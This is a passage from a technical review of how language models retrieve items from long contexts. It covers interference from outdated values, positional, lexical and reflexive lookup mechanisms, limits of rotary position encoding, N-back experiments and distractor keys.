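| Qwen2.5-7B, with a sentence of reasoning | 0 | 32 |
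| GPT-4o, with a sentence of reasoning | 4 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |

GPT-4o answered all 36 questions correctly when neutral text replaced the old values or when the same number of updates applied to other records. Its failures therefore came from repeated updates to the same key. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors, but 36 correct answers out of 36 are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%.

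These results contradict Wang and Sun's suggestion that weak resistance to old values is inherent in transformers. The successful models were newer and also had much more room to reason, so the results don't show why they succeeded. They also don't show how these models would do on PI-LLM, where a model has to answer about 46 keys at once.

Newer models still fail when updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which *RealCLI* (2026) dates to May and July 2026. Each log recorded 2,048 operations on 16 items in 16 slots. Some operations moved items between two, three or four slots. When asked which item was in a given slot at the end of the log, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18. Another nine Opus responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the input listed the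 final contents of the slots.

The latest entry for a slot may record only that its contents came from another slot, so the model has to follow a long chain of moves. This is a different problem from choosing among identical keys. In one case, Opus traced an item correctly through 210 moves and then followed the wrong slot. Even at 99.5% accuracy per move, a chain of 210 would succeed only 35% of the time. All 13 wrong items that Opus named had once been in the slot in question. This is weak evidence that Opus confused old values with current ones, because with so many moves among 16 slots, almost any wrong item would have been there at some point.

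Ordinary revisions caused much less trouble. Guo and colleagues gave four reasoning models a series of changing requirements and asked them to book venues or schedule sessions. Each model chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were incomplete or in the wrong format, and none clearly chose a worse option.

### A proposed remedy that weakens old values

*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes SleepGate, a method that teaches a model to discount old values. It compares the stored entries for earlier tokens and marks an entry as outdated if a later one seems to concern the same subject. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model adds 5 · ln r to that entry's attention score. An entry with r = 0.01 loses about 23 points, which almost eliminates its attention weight.

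Xie trained a transformer with about 800,000 parameters on streams of updates to a single key. In the table, the number of values in the stream includes the current value.

| Values in the stream | Accuracy with SleepGate | Answers that were old values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% |

The five alternatives that Xie tested never exceeded 18%, but this comparison provides little evidence about interference. An ordinary transformer with the same training budget scored only 8% when the stream contained a single value. It had not learned the basic lookup, so its failures with more values cannot be attributed to interference from older values.

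Xie suggests that SleepGate fails on longer streams partly because small amounts of attention leak to many old entries. This is unlikely for entries that the network suppresses. If suppression lowers the attention scores of 29 old entries by 23 points each, and they would otherwise tie with the current entry, together they receive only about three billionths of its weight. It is more plausible that, as Xie also suggests, the network cannot distinguish so many similar entries and leaves some old ones unsuppressed. Limited training may also have contributed, since the network trained on streams of 30 values only near the end.

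## Does the model find an item by its position or by its content?

Language models use both position and content to find an item, and the balance depends partly on how they encode position. Among 22 open models, those that encode position the same way in every layer relied more on an item's place in the list, while those that vary the encoding between layers relied more on its content. In a comparison of three small models, the one that relied most on content was also the worst at telling similar keys apart.

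### Three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by "Who loves pie?" Earlier research, with its strongest evidence from lists of two or three entries, suggested that a model works out which entry mentions pie, here the second, and returns the person from that entry. In longer lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine three mechanisms, which differ in the information that reaches the last token of the prompt:

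- **Positional:** the number of the entry that contains the queried item. The model returns the answer from the entry with that number.
- **Lexical:** the queried item itself. The model returns whatever the list pairs with it.
- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer. The model returns the word that the pointer picks out.

The lexical mechanism resembles the induction head in the phone example, where the token 8 carries the tag "preceded by Anna". Only a token after the queried item can carry such a tag, because a left-to-right model cannot add information about "pie" to the earlier token "Ann". For "Who loves pie?", the model instead stores a pointer to "Ann" at the first "pie". The "pie" in the question copies this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Ann".

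Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention from the queried item in the question to parts of the list. When the answer came first in its entry, blocking attention to the item's earlier mention and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked attention to every item in the list. The lexical mechanism can therefore use the wording of the question, while the reflexive mechanism must get its pointer from the list.

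### The boxes example

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bottle is in box C | The bottle is in box Q |
| 2 | The pen is in box A | The ball is in box A |
| 3 | The ball is in box Q | The pen is in box C |
| 4 | The rock is in box N | The rock is in box N |
| Question | Which box is the rock in? | Which box is the pen in? |

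The correct answers are N for the original prompt and C for the second. The researchers ran the second prompt and copied the residual stream at its last token into the run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. The remaining layers then search the original list using information from the second prompt. Each mechanism predicts a different answer:

- Q if the copied information means "third entry" (positional)
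- A if it means "pen" (lexical)
- C if it points to the token C (reflexive)
- N if the copy has no effect

An answer of C could also mean that the copied state already contained the finished answer. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the original prompt, such as "cod" in a list of foods. The model did not return this word when they copied the state at the usual layer, but it did when they copied the state one layer later. So the state at the usual layer holds a pointer, which works only if the word it points to is in the original prompt's list.

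### Position is imprecise in the middle of a list

In lists of 20 entries, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last entry. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from nearby entries. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise, and each raised the score of a single entry.

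Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to entries p, l and r, the score of entry i is

Yᵢ = w · N(i; p, σ²) + a · [i = l] + b · [i = r]

Here N is a bell curve centred on p, and a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on p, and the weights a and b depend on l and r. When fitted to one of the ten tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the formula predicted probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike reduced the similarity to 0.85. A purely positional account scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every entry the same probability.

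The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The number of entries mattered more than the length of the text, since padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-entry list changed little. However, spreading about 10,000 tokens of filler across the whole list weakened the lexical mechanism and nearly eliminated positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first entry.

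In the patched runs, the mechanisms are made to point to different entries, but in an ordinary prompt they usually point to the same one. When the researchers made two of the mechanisms point to the same entry, the model consistently returned it. A distractor in an ordinary prompt therefore probably has to overcome the mechanisms' combined effect.

### Which distractors should mislead each mechanism?

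The items in these lists were all different, and the researchers did not choose any to resemble each other. The vulnerabilities below are therefore inferences from how the mechanisms work, except for the errors at neighbouring positions.

| Mechanism | Distractor that should mislead it | Example for "Which box is the pen in?" |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | An entry close to the target in the list | The box in the next entry, whatever it holds |
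| Lexical | An entry whose key resembles the queried one | The box that holds a pencil, or an old location of the pen |
| Reflexive | A word that resembles the answer | Box O instead of box Q |

If the model finds an item by its position, items at neighbouring positions can act as lures. Under the reflexive mechanism, an exact second copy of a one-word answer should be harmless because either copy gives the right output. But the model also has to fetch the pointer to the answer from the list, so an item that closely resembles the queried one could supply a pointer to the wrong answer.

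Similar keys can also cause errors in the positional mechanism. Before the model can carry forward the pen's entry number, it has to find the pen, and it could find the pencil instead. Position could help only after that, since two entries with similar keys still have different numbers.

The mechanisms also interact. The lexical signal had more effect when it pointed to an entry near the one the positional mechanism indicated. If this also applies to near-matches, a pencil should interfere more next to the pen than far from it, but the experiments did not test this.

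### How position encoding shifts the balance

The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied all use rotary position encoding in every layer. This method rotates pairs of numbers within each query and key. Some pairs rotate quickly as position increases and others slowly, and a setting called the base determines how slowly the slowest pairs rotate.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 open models, using 1,000 prompt pairs for each of 29 tasks. Thirteen models, from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, apply the same rotary encoding in every layer. The other nine are hybrids, which vary the encoding between layers. Most hybrids combine local layers, where a token attends only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers that cover the whole input. Gemma-3 uses slower rotation in its global layers, and Gemma-4 also rotates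 only part of each vector there. Command R7B and SmolLM3 have some layers with no position encoding.

For each model, Enouen and Galhotra divided the number of positional answers by the combined number of lexical and reflexive answers. The table shows the models with the highest and lowest ratios and the two closest to the boundary between the groups.

| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Ratio |
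|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same in every layer | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same in every layer | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | Varies | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Varies | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 0.28 |

Every model with uniform encoding had a higher ratio than every hybrid, but the gap between the lowest uniform model and the highest hybrid is small, and the groups overlap on some tasks. The uniform models also rely on position only in a weak sense. Position was the largest of the three shares in all 13 uniform models, but it exceeded the two content mechanisms combined in only four.

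The ratio leaves out answers that match no mechanism, which made up 43% of the total for Qwen3 1.7B and 41% for SmolLM3. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments, such answers clustered around the entry the positional mechanism indicated, so the ratio may understate the role of position. For Gemma-4 12B, 40% of the copies had no effect, which leaves less evidence about how that model retrieves items.

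Removing position encoding from attention does not always produce a low ratio. Granite-4.0-H 1B has none in its attention layers, yet its ratio was 0.60, about the same as Llama-3.1 8B's. Granite has nine recurrent layers for every attention layer, and these process tokens in order, so they may supply the missing position information. The comparison is uncertain because nearly half of Granite's answers matched none of the three mechanisms.

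### A controlled comparison

The 22 models also differ in size, training data and many other details. To isolate the encoding, Enouen and Galhotra turned to models from Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. These have 665 million parameters and share the same training settings, but come in three designs:

- **All-rotary:** every layer attends to the whole input and uses rotary encoding.
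- **Windowed rotary:** half the layers attend only to a 128-token window, and every layer uses rotary encoding.
- **Hybrid:** the layers alternate in the same way, but those that attend to the whole input have no position encoding.

Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, then on another 5 billion with inputs of up to 32,000. The table shows results on the boxes task after the first stage, with 10,000 prompt pairs per model. The last two columns show the results of a separate test of the information available at each box letter.

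| Design | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Ratio | Place in list, probe accuracy | Object in box, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rotary | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Windowed rotary | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Hybrid | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Adding windows alone did not shift these models toward content, but adding windows and removing the position encoding from the full-attention layers did. The second training stage gave a similar result, with ratios of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13. But even the all-rotary model answered mostly by content. The boxes task favours the lexical mechanism, and these small models cannot do most of the other tasks reliably.

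The full-attention layers do most of the long-range lookup. In smaller hybrids, Qiao and colleagues limited either these layers or the less compute-intensive ones to about 2,000 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers sharply worsened the models' predictions on long documents, while limiting the others made little difference. The hybrid design thus removes position encoding from the layers that find distant items.

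Enouen and Galhotra trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at each box letter, in the layer they had patched, to predict the letter's place in a list of 20. Guessing would give 5% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 12 percentage points lower for the hybrid than for the all-rotary model, while a similar classifier for the paired object was equally accurate on both.

They suggest that the hybrid has difficulty learning an item's overall position because its rotary layers attend to only 128 tokens at a time and its other layers have to infer position indirectly. If so, a smaller window should strengthen the shift toward content, but they have not tested this. At 82.7%, the probe still finds most of the information about position, but it can't show whether the model uses that information.

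*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) found that attention without position encoding spreads more widely than rotary attention in the same model and tends to locate information only coarsely.

### The confusable-key test

Enouen and Galhotra then tested whether the three designs differ in how well they choose among similar keys. They inserted four key-value pairs into a long text of essays and asked for the value of one key, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. Each value was a seven-digit number, and each key was four hyphenated words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo".

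The four keys had zero, one, two or three words in common. The researchers shuffled the words in each key separately, so a key with three shared words might be "sudo-daughter-lamp-others". The model had to find the one word that differed without help from word order. The researchers ran 500 prompts at each level of similarity and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right number.

The table shows the results at 16,000 tokens. The last two rows come from RULER, a standard set of long-context tests, and require the model to return every requested value.

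| Task | All-rotary | Windowed rotary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, no shared words | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| One key, one shared word | 90.8% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| One key, two shared words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| One key, three shared words | 70.8% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| All values of one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |
| Values of several keys | 35.0% | 38.4% | 85.7% |

Similar keys made the task harder for every design. The all-rotary model's lead over the hybrid grew from 9 points with no shared words to 27 with two, then narrowed to 18 with three. At 32,000 tokens, the all-rotary model fell from 96.8% to 67.6% and the hybrid from 76.0% to 38.6%. But the hybrid did far better when the task required all the values. Its average over RULER's 13 tasks was higher too, at 58.3 compared with 47.1. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that searching by content is good at finding everything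 relevant but poor at rejecting competitors.

The windowed rotary model complicates this explanation. At 16,000 tokens it relied on position more than the all-rotary model but was less accurate at every level of similarity. At 32,000 tokens the two had almost the same ratio, but the windowed model was 14 to 25 points less accurate. Enouen and Galhotra point out that about half of its errors at this length contained none of the four numbers. Most of these were endless repetitions.

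The paper's account has more support when only errors that return a competitor's value are counted. With two shared words at 32,000 tokens, the all-rotary model made this error in about 15% of all trials, the windowed model in 22% and the hybrid in 44%. Key confusion is therefore much more common in the hybrid, which relies more on content.

This is still a correlation across three designs, with one trained model each. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of each accuracy is at most about 4 points, but how much accuracy would vary between training runs is unknown. Removing the encoding may also have changed more than the balance between mechanisms. A stronger test would shift that balance within one model and measure whether the model then confuses similar keys more often.

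Enouen and Galhotra also measured the mechanisms on short lists of boxes, not on the key test, where the mix of mechanisms could be different. A positional lookup still has to match the queried key first, so it is not obvious why relying on position should protect against similar keys. One of the hybrid's largest gains in RULER came on another task with several keys, so it is not always worse at choosing among competitors. Enouen and Galhotra did not run the key test on the larger hybrids in their survey. The experiment clearly shows that similar keys cause errors and that these models differ in how often, but it only suggests why.

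### Limits of rotary encoding

Rotary encoding has its own weakness in long inputs. For a fixed query and key at distance m, the score is a sum of waves, one for each rotating pair:

S(m) = a₁ · cos(ω₁m + φ₁) + a₂ · cos(ω₂m + φ₂) + …

The vectors' contents determine the amplitudes a and the starting angles φ, while the speeds ω are fixed. In a typical setup with Llama 3's base and an input of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

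Because two keys have different waves, the order of their scores can change with distance. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the example of the query "country". The key for "France" may score higher than the key for "chair" at one distance and lower at another, though neither key's content has changed. An irrelevant word can thus become a near-match just because of its position.

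Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that the probability of such a reversal approaches one half as the input grows. A head also becomes no more likely to favour a nearby position than a much more distant one. Some scores stay exactly the same when a key moves or when another token replaces it. Intuitively, many waves of different speeds, sampled at a random distance, add up to something like a random number centred on zero, so the difference between two keys' scores is about as likely to be negative as positive.

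Wu, Du and Peng set out the assumptions behind the proof:

- The query and key vectors are fixed, and only their relative position varies at random.
- No single wave dominates the sum.
- The amplitudes meet further regularity conditions, which the estimates for particular input lengths require.
- The estimate for reversals compares a key with a hypothetical one that has the same amplitudes and perfectly aligned waves.

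Raising the base slows the waves, which keeps the order of two keys stable over longer distances but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Du and colleagues prove that no base preserves both abilities. The theory covers only a single attention head, as one of the researchers notes on the paper's discussion page. The team also tested complete models on the task of finding the k-th item in a list, and reports that multiple heads and layers did not overcome the problem.

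Trained heads may avoid much of the risk of reversals by relying on the slow pairs. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested this by zeroing parts of the queries and keys in retrieval heads. Removing the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions reduced recall of a hidden passphrase from 100% to 18%, while removing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Scores from slow pairs change little with distance, so a head that depends on them does not fit a model in which many waves matter equally.

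Bayram also compared four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found no sign that models with a higher RoPE base have fewer retrieval heads. Llama-2, with a base of 10,000, had 42 such heads, and Llama-3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the base. The passphrase was also surrounded by unrelated text, so the tests provide little evidence about similar keys.

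Wu, Du and Peng's own theorem allows the waves to have very different amplitudes. It shows that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys has an input length beyond which a head can't both keep reversals rare and respond clearly to a one-token shift. They then used recorded queries and keys from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to estimate whether reversals or weak sensitivity to position was the relatively worse problem in each of 49 task settings. Reversals tended to be worse in reasoning tasks, while weak sensitivity tended to be worse in retrieval with several keys.

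That diagnosis fits the idea that position helps a model choose among competing keys, but interventions based on it gave mixed results. The researchers strengthened the fast pairs in 5% of heads by a factor of 2.5. On the hardest version of the multi-key task, Qwen's accuracy rose from 64% to 71%, while Llama's fell from 54% to zero. Smaller changes to Llama did not help on this task either. Their largest reported gain for Llama, 25 points, came from a different task with 12 questions, so it amounts to three more correct answers.

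The small hybrid avoids almost all distance-driven reversals because its full-attention layers do not rotate queries and keys, and its rotary layers compare tokens only within a 128-token window. Yet it confused similar keys more often than the all-rotary model did, so reversals are unlikely to be the main cause of errors in the confusable-key test.

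## When a distractor changes the answer, did attention pick the wrong item?

Attention picks the wrong item in only some of these errors. When 15 language models wrongly accepted a distractor in a memory test, their attention had nearly always favoured a neighbour of the target, usually the distractor itself. When they missed a true match, their attention was usually on the right item and the error arose afterwards. In a test with several images, the final token's own attention to distractors did little harm. Distractors did much more harm through the question's tokens, which had attended to the irrelevant images.

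### Three routes to a wrong answer

An attention head may attend to the distractor and pass on the wrong value. Or the head may attend to the target, while the distractor's content affects the answer through other heads or earlier layers. The distractor may also act indirectly, by changing the model's representations of other tokens that the answer depends on, or by drawing attention away from a token whose information the model needed.

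| Route | What the attention weights should show | Change that should repair the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to the distractor | The distractor outranks the target | Lower the distractor's score |
| The distractor's content corrupts the decision | The target ranks first | Remove the distractor's content without moving attention |
| The distractor acts indirectly | The final token's attention may look normal | Stop other tokens from attending to the distractor |

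Attention weights alone are correlational evidence. They show which item a head weighted most, but the answer may have depended on another head. Causal evidence requires changing one part of the computation while keeping the input fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues did this by restoring the one cell their patch had attacked, and object detection largely recovered.

### Fifteen models on the N-back task

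Dongyu Gong's *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* compares the first two routes using an N-back task on series of letters. In the series r, t, k, r with N = 2, the model must compare the last r with t, two places earlier, so the answer is "no match". The r three places back is a lure.

Gong tested open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved series and a test series of 24 consonants with four lures. The prompt gave the correct answer for every earlier letter, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers.

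A model that leans toward "no match" can have high accuracy without detecting matches well. Gong therefore used d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = z(share of matches accepted) − z(share of non-matches accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. At N = 2, Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 88% of matches and 15% of non-matches. The z values are 1.17 and −1.04, so d′ is about 2.2. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, even if it gives one answer more often than the other.

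The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models accepted a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, but only 4% of other non-matches. They accepted about 88% of true matches, only slightly more than the share of lures. Their answers depended on whether a letter had appeared nearby, but barely on whether it was in the right place.

The models may have misunderstood the task. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), found that weaker models differ from stronger ones in how well they understand the N-back task and keep to it, as well as in retrieval. To check for this, Gong looked for the "k-back" rule that best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the required one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or above. But this check covers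 only exact k-back rules, so it could miss a looser one. For example, a model that accepted any letter repeated within the last three places would also accept the neighbouring lures at N = 2.

### Two explanations for the same errors

One explanation is that attention is too spread out to separate neighbouring positions. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained small transformers on the N-back task to test whether attention limits working memory capacity. They found that attention became more spread out as N rose and accuracy fell. Hu and Lewis likewise observed that better models tended to attend more to the item they had to retrieve.

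Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed a different explanation in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They found that pretrained models represent several remembered items in an overlapping form and must suppress the irrelevant ones to answer. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

Both explanations predict errors close to the target. An average over all trials cannot distinguish them, because attention could be on the target in most trials and on a neighbour in exactly the trials the model gets wrong. Gong therefore examined the errors separately.

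### Missed matches

Gong first used activation patching to find the heads the task depends on. Gong ran each model on two series that differed only in the target letter, which reversed the correct answer, then copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. At N = 2, copying the most important head alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

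Gong compared the five most important heads' attention on the target's line of text with their attention on the lines just before and after it. Attention counted as on target if neither neighbour received more. It was on target for about 90% of the matches that models answered correctly. Attention was off target for a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of the missed matches at N = 2, 3 and 4, but it should have been off target for most of them if blurred attention caused the misses.

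A classifier trained on correct trials then estimated which answer the heads' outputs supported. In 41% to 57% of misses, attention was on the correct item but the outputs already supported "no match". In another 27% to 43%, the outputs supported the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

The measure is lenient because it ignores every line except the target's and its two neighbours. A head could put most of its attention on a more distant letter and still count as on target. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was an important exception to the medians, with attention off target for 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. GPT-2 Large had similar figures, but Gong left it out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines.

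The five selected heads may not represent the largest model well. Gong replaced the outputs of each model's ten most important heads with their averages, which removes information about the particular series. This lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B, so other heads probably account for much of the larger model's d′.

### Lures

The pattern reverses for lures. When a model accepted a lure, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target's in 91% to 96% of cases. These heads seem to search for earlier copies of the current letter, and on a lure trial the only nearby copy is the lure. In Gong's view, the mistake is treating that copy as a match even though it is in the wrong place, not failing to locate the target.

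To test whether the models had the information to avoid this mistake, Gong trained a linear classifier to tell true matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. The table gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random match above a random lure, where guessing gives 0.5, and the share of lures wrongly accepted by the models that the classifier identified correctly. All figures are medians over the 15 models.

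| N | Ranking by the model's own answers | Ranking by the classifier | Accepted lures that the classifier identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 86% |

The models had therefore computed the matching letter's position but made little use of it. This information was less complete in the GPT-2 models at N = 3, where the classifier identified only 53% to 69% of the accepted lures.

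However, the classifier learned this exact distinction from many labelled examples, while the language models had an instruction and three solved series. The gap between them may exist partly because the language models never learned which information the task requires. A classifier can also extract information that the model cannot use.

Gong concludes that the limit lies in "readout", the use of retrieved information, rather than in locating it. That conclusion fits the missed matches much better than the lure errors. The relevant letter is the one N places back, and in nearly all lure errors attention favoured a different one. But this doesn't establish that attention caused the errors. Gong reports that attention was off target for about three quarters of all correctly answered non-matches, and gives no separate figure for correctly rejected lures. If attention favours the lure just as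 often when the model rejects it, a later step must determine whether the model answers correctly.

### What the interventions change

Gong then altered the models' internal computations at N = 2, 3 and 4. The table shows the median changes in d′.

| Intervention | Change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Average out the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Average out ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |
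| Sharpen the top three heads (temperature 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (temperature 2) | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the letter identity of every non-target item | +0.60 |
| Remove random information of the same size from those items | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |

To remove letter identity, Gong found the 19 directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 possible letters, then reduced each non-target item's component along them at every layer. This raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the model's 2.42 at N = 2 without the intervention. When Gong repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction, the median gain in d′ was 0.11.

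A simple formula explains why the letter content could matter more than the sharpness of a few heads:

d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

S is the difference the target produces between matches and non-matches. The bias β comes from distractors and is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. σ_D² is the variance from distractor content, and σ_z² is the variance from all other noise. Removing half of the distractor content halves both β and σ_D. If S = 3, β = −1 and both standard deviations are 1, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2. A head that already gives the target nearly all its attention adds little distractor content, so sharpening its attention can remove little. The formula predicts that removing all distractor content will raise d′ the most, but in the experiment this raised d′ by only 0.46.

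These interventions are causal evidence that the distractors' letters produce many of the errors. They are weaker evidence about the route, for two reasons.

If a distractor already has a higher attention score than the target, sharpening attention only increases the distractor's weight. The small effect of sharpening is therefore evidence against attention being spread too widely, but not against attention picking the wrong item.

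Removing letter identity should also affect attention, not only the content that reaches the decision, because heads compute their keys from the same residual stream. A lure that has lost half its letter identity should match the query less well and attract less attention. Gong's formula treats attention as fixed, but the experiment lets it change. The gain came from fewer false alarms, whose median rate fell from 23% to 9% at N = 2 and 3, while the share of matches accepted barely changed. Since models rarely accepted other non-matches, most of the avoided errors were probably lure errors, in which attention had favoured the wrong line.

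A cleaner test would remove the lure's letter from the values but leave the keys intact, much as Dinh and colleagues swapped values between prompts. If the errors then disappeared, the content of the values must have caused them without changing where attention went.

### When one attention layer is the limit

Attention limits performance in a transformer with a single attention layer, no residual stream and no further processing. Gong trained 300 of these models, 50 for each N from 1 to 6, and their average d′ fell from 2.67 to 2.15 as N rose.

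Such a model outputs a weighted average of letter vectors. If the weights are fixed, each letter contributes separately, and no sum of separate contributions can show whether two letters are the same. The model therefore has to compare the letters through its attention weights, which must differ between matches and non-matches. Gong confirmed this by forcing the trained models to split their attention in a fixed way between the current letter and the target. Although attention was on exactly the right positions, d′ fell to almost zero.

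Even here, blurred position is not the main cause of the decline. The margin that position alone gave the target over its neighbours did not shrink steadily with N, and models with a larger margin did not accept fewer lures. Attention to the target changed between matches and non-matches, and the size of that change predicted d′ better than the margin did.

A second layer and a residual stream remove the limit. The first layer can copy the letter N places earlier into the current position, and the next step can compare the two letters without competition from the rest of the series. With learned position codes, two-layer models scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Models without a position code failed, as did models whose code only penalises distance, because neither can single out the letter exactly N places back.

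Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer can learn the task perfectly. The 15 pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, so a lack of depth doesn't explain their errors. But the small models trained only on this task, whereas the pretrained ones had to infer it from a prompt.

### Keys that silence a feature

A distractor can also do harm by drawing attention away from another token, even if the distractor itself contributes almost nothing. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in GPT-2 small. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then describes a head's output features in terms of features at the tokens the head reads.

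One output feature in the first layer normally becomes active at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, the feature stays inactive. The table shows how strongly each earlier token's feature matches the query feature for "com", and how much attending to that token promotes the output feature.

| Earlier token | Match with "com" | Effect on the output feature |
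|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

Friedman and colleagues call "twitter" a distractor key. They define the term relative to an output feature's strongest pairing of a query feature and a key feature. A distractor key is another key feature that matches the same query feature better than the paired key feature does, but has a negative effect on the output feature.

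In the example, the negative effect of "twitter" is small. Suppose all the features have an activation of 10, and "://" and "twitter" are the only tokens that compete. The attention score is 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so "://" gets 14% of the weight. The input to the output feature falls from 1.19 to about 0.11. Lost attention to "://" accounts for 1.02 of this drop, and the negative effect of "twitter" accounts for 0.06.

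Distractor keys are common, though the paper's figures vary. In the first layer, it reports absence rules, the pattern that distractor keys produce, in over a quarter of features. Among first-layer features that follow a simple two-token rule, it reports at least one distractor in over a third. In its results, it finds a distractor key for a majority of these rule-following features, and the share grows in higher layers. The researchers checked only the strongest pairing for each feature and call the result a rough estimate. A distractor key has an effect only when it appears in the text, which happened in 5% to 25% of the examples that contained the main pair.

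Features were less active, on average, in examples that contained the distractor key. To test whether the key was responsible, Friedman and colleagues prepended one to four copies of a word that triggers it to examples that activated a first-layer feature. Activation fell further with each copy. This is causal evidence that the added words suppress the feature, but they describe no comparison with neutral words, which would also receive some attention and shift the position of every later token.

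An inactive feature is not necessarily an error. The model may have learned to treat Twitter links differently from other web addresses, in which case the distractor key makes the feature more specific. The experiment measured feature activity, not whether the model's predictions became worse.

### Words that become likelier because they appeared

Sometimes attention cannot pick the right item because the input doesn't contain it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", which a model can do using what it learned in training. When "Japan is in Asia" preceded the sentence, a model could switch its answer from "Europe" to "Asia".

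Niu and colleagues found that models become more likely to output any token that appears in the prompt, even a single irrelevant one chosen at random, such as "Promotion", an effect they call contextual entrainment. Unrelated context also made the correct answer less likely, while related context made it more likely. For example, a sentence about the language of Russia changed one model's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" from "love" and "football" to "Spanish".

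False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The increase for "Africa" after "Japan is in Africa" was greater than the increase for "Asia" after "Japan is in Asia". Simply copying earlier tokens would not produce this difference, so the meaning of the context must also matter.

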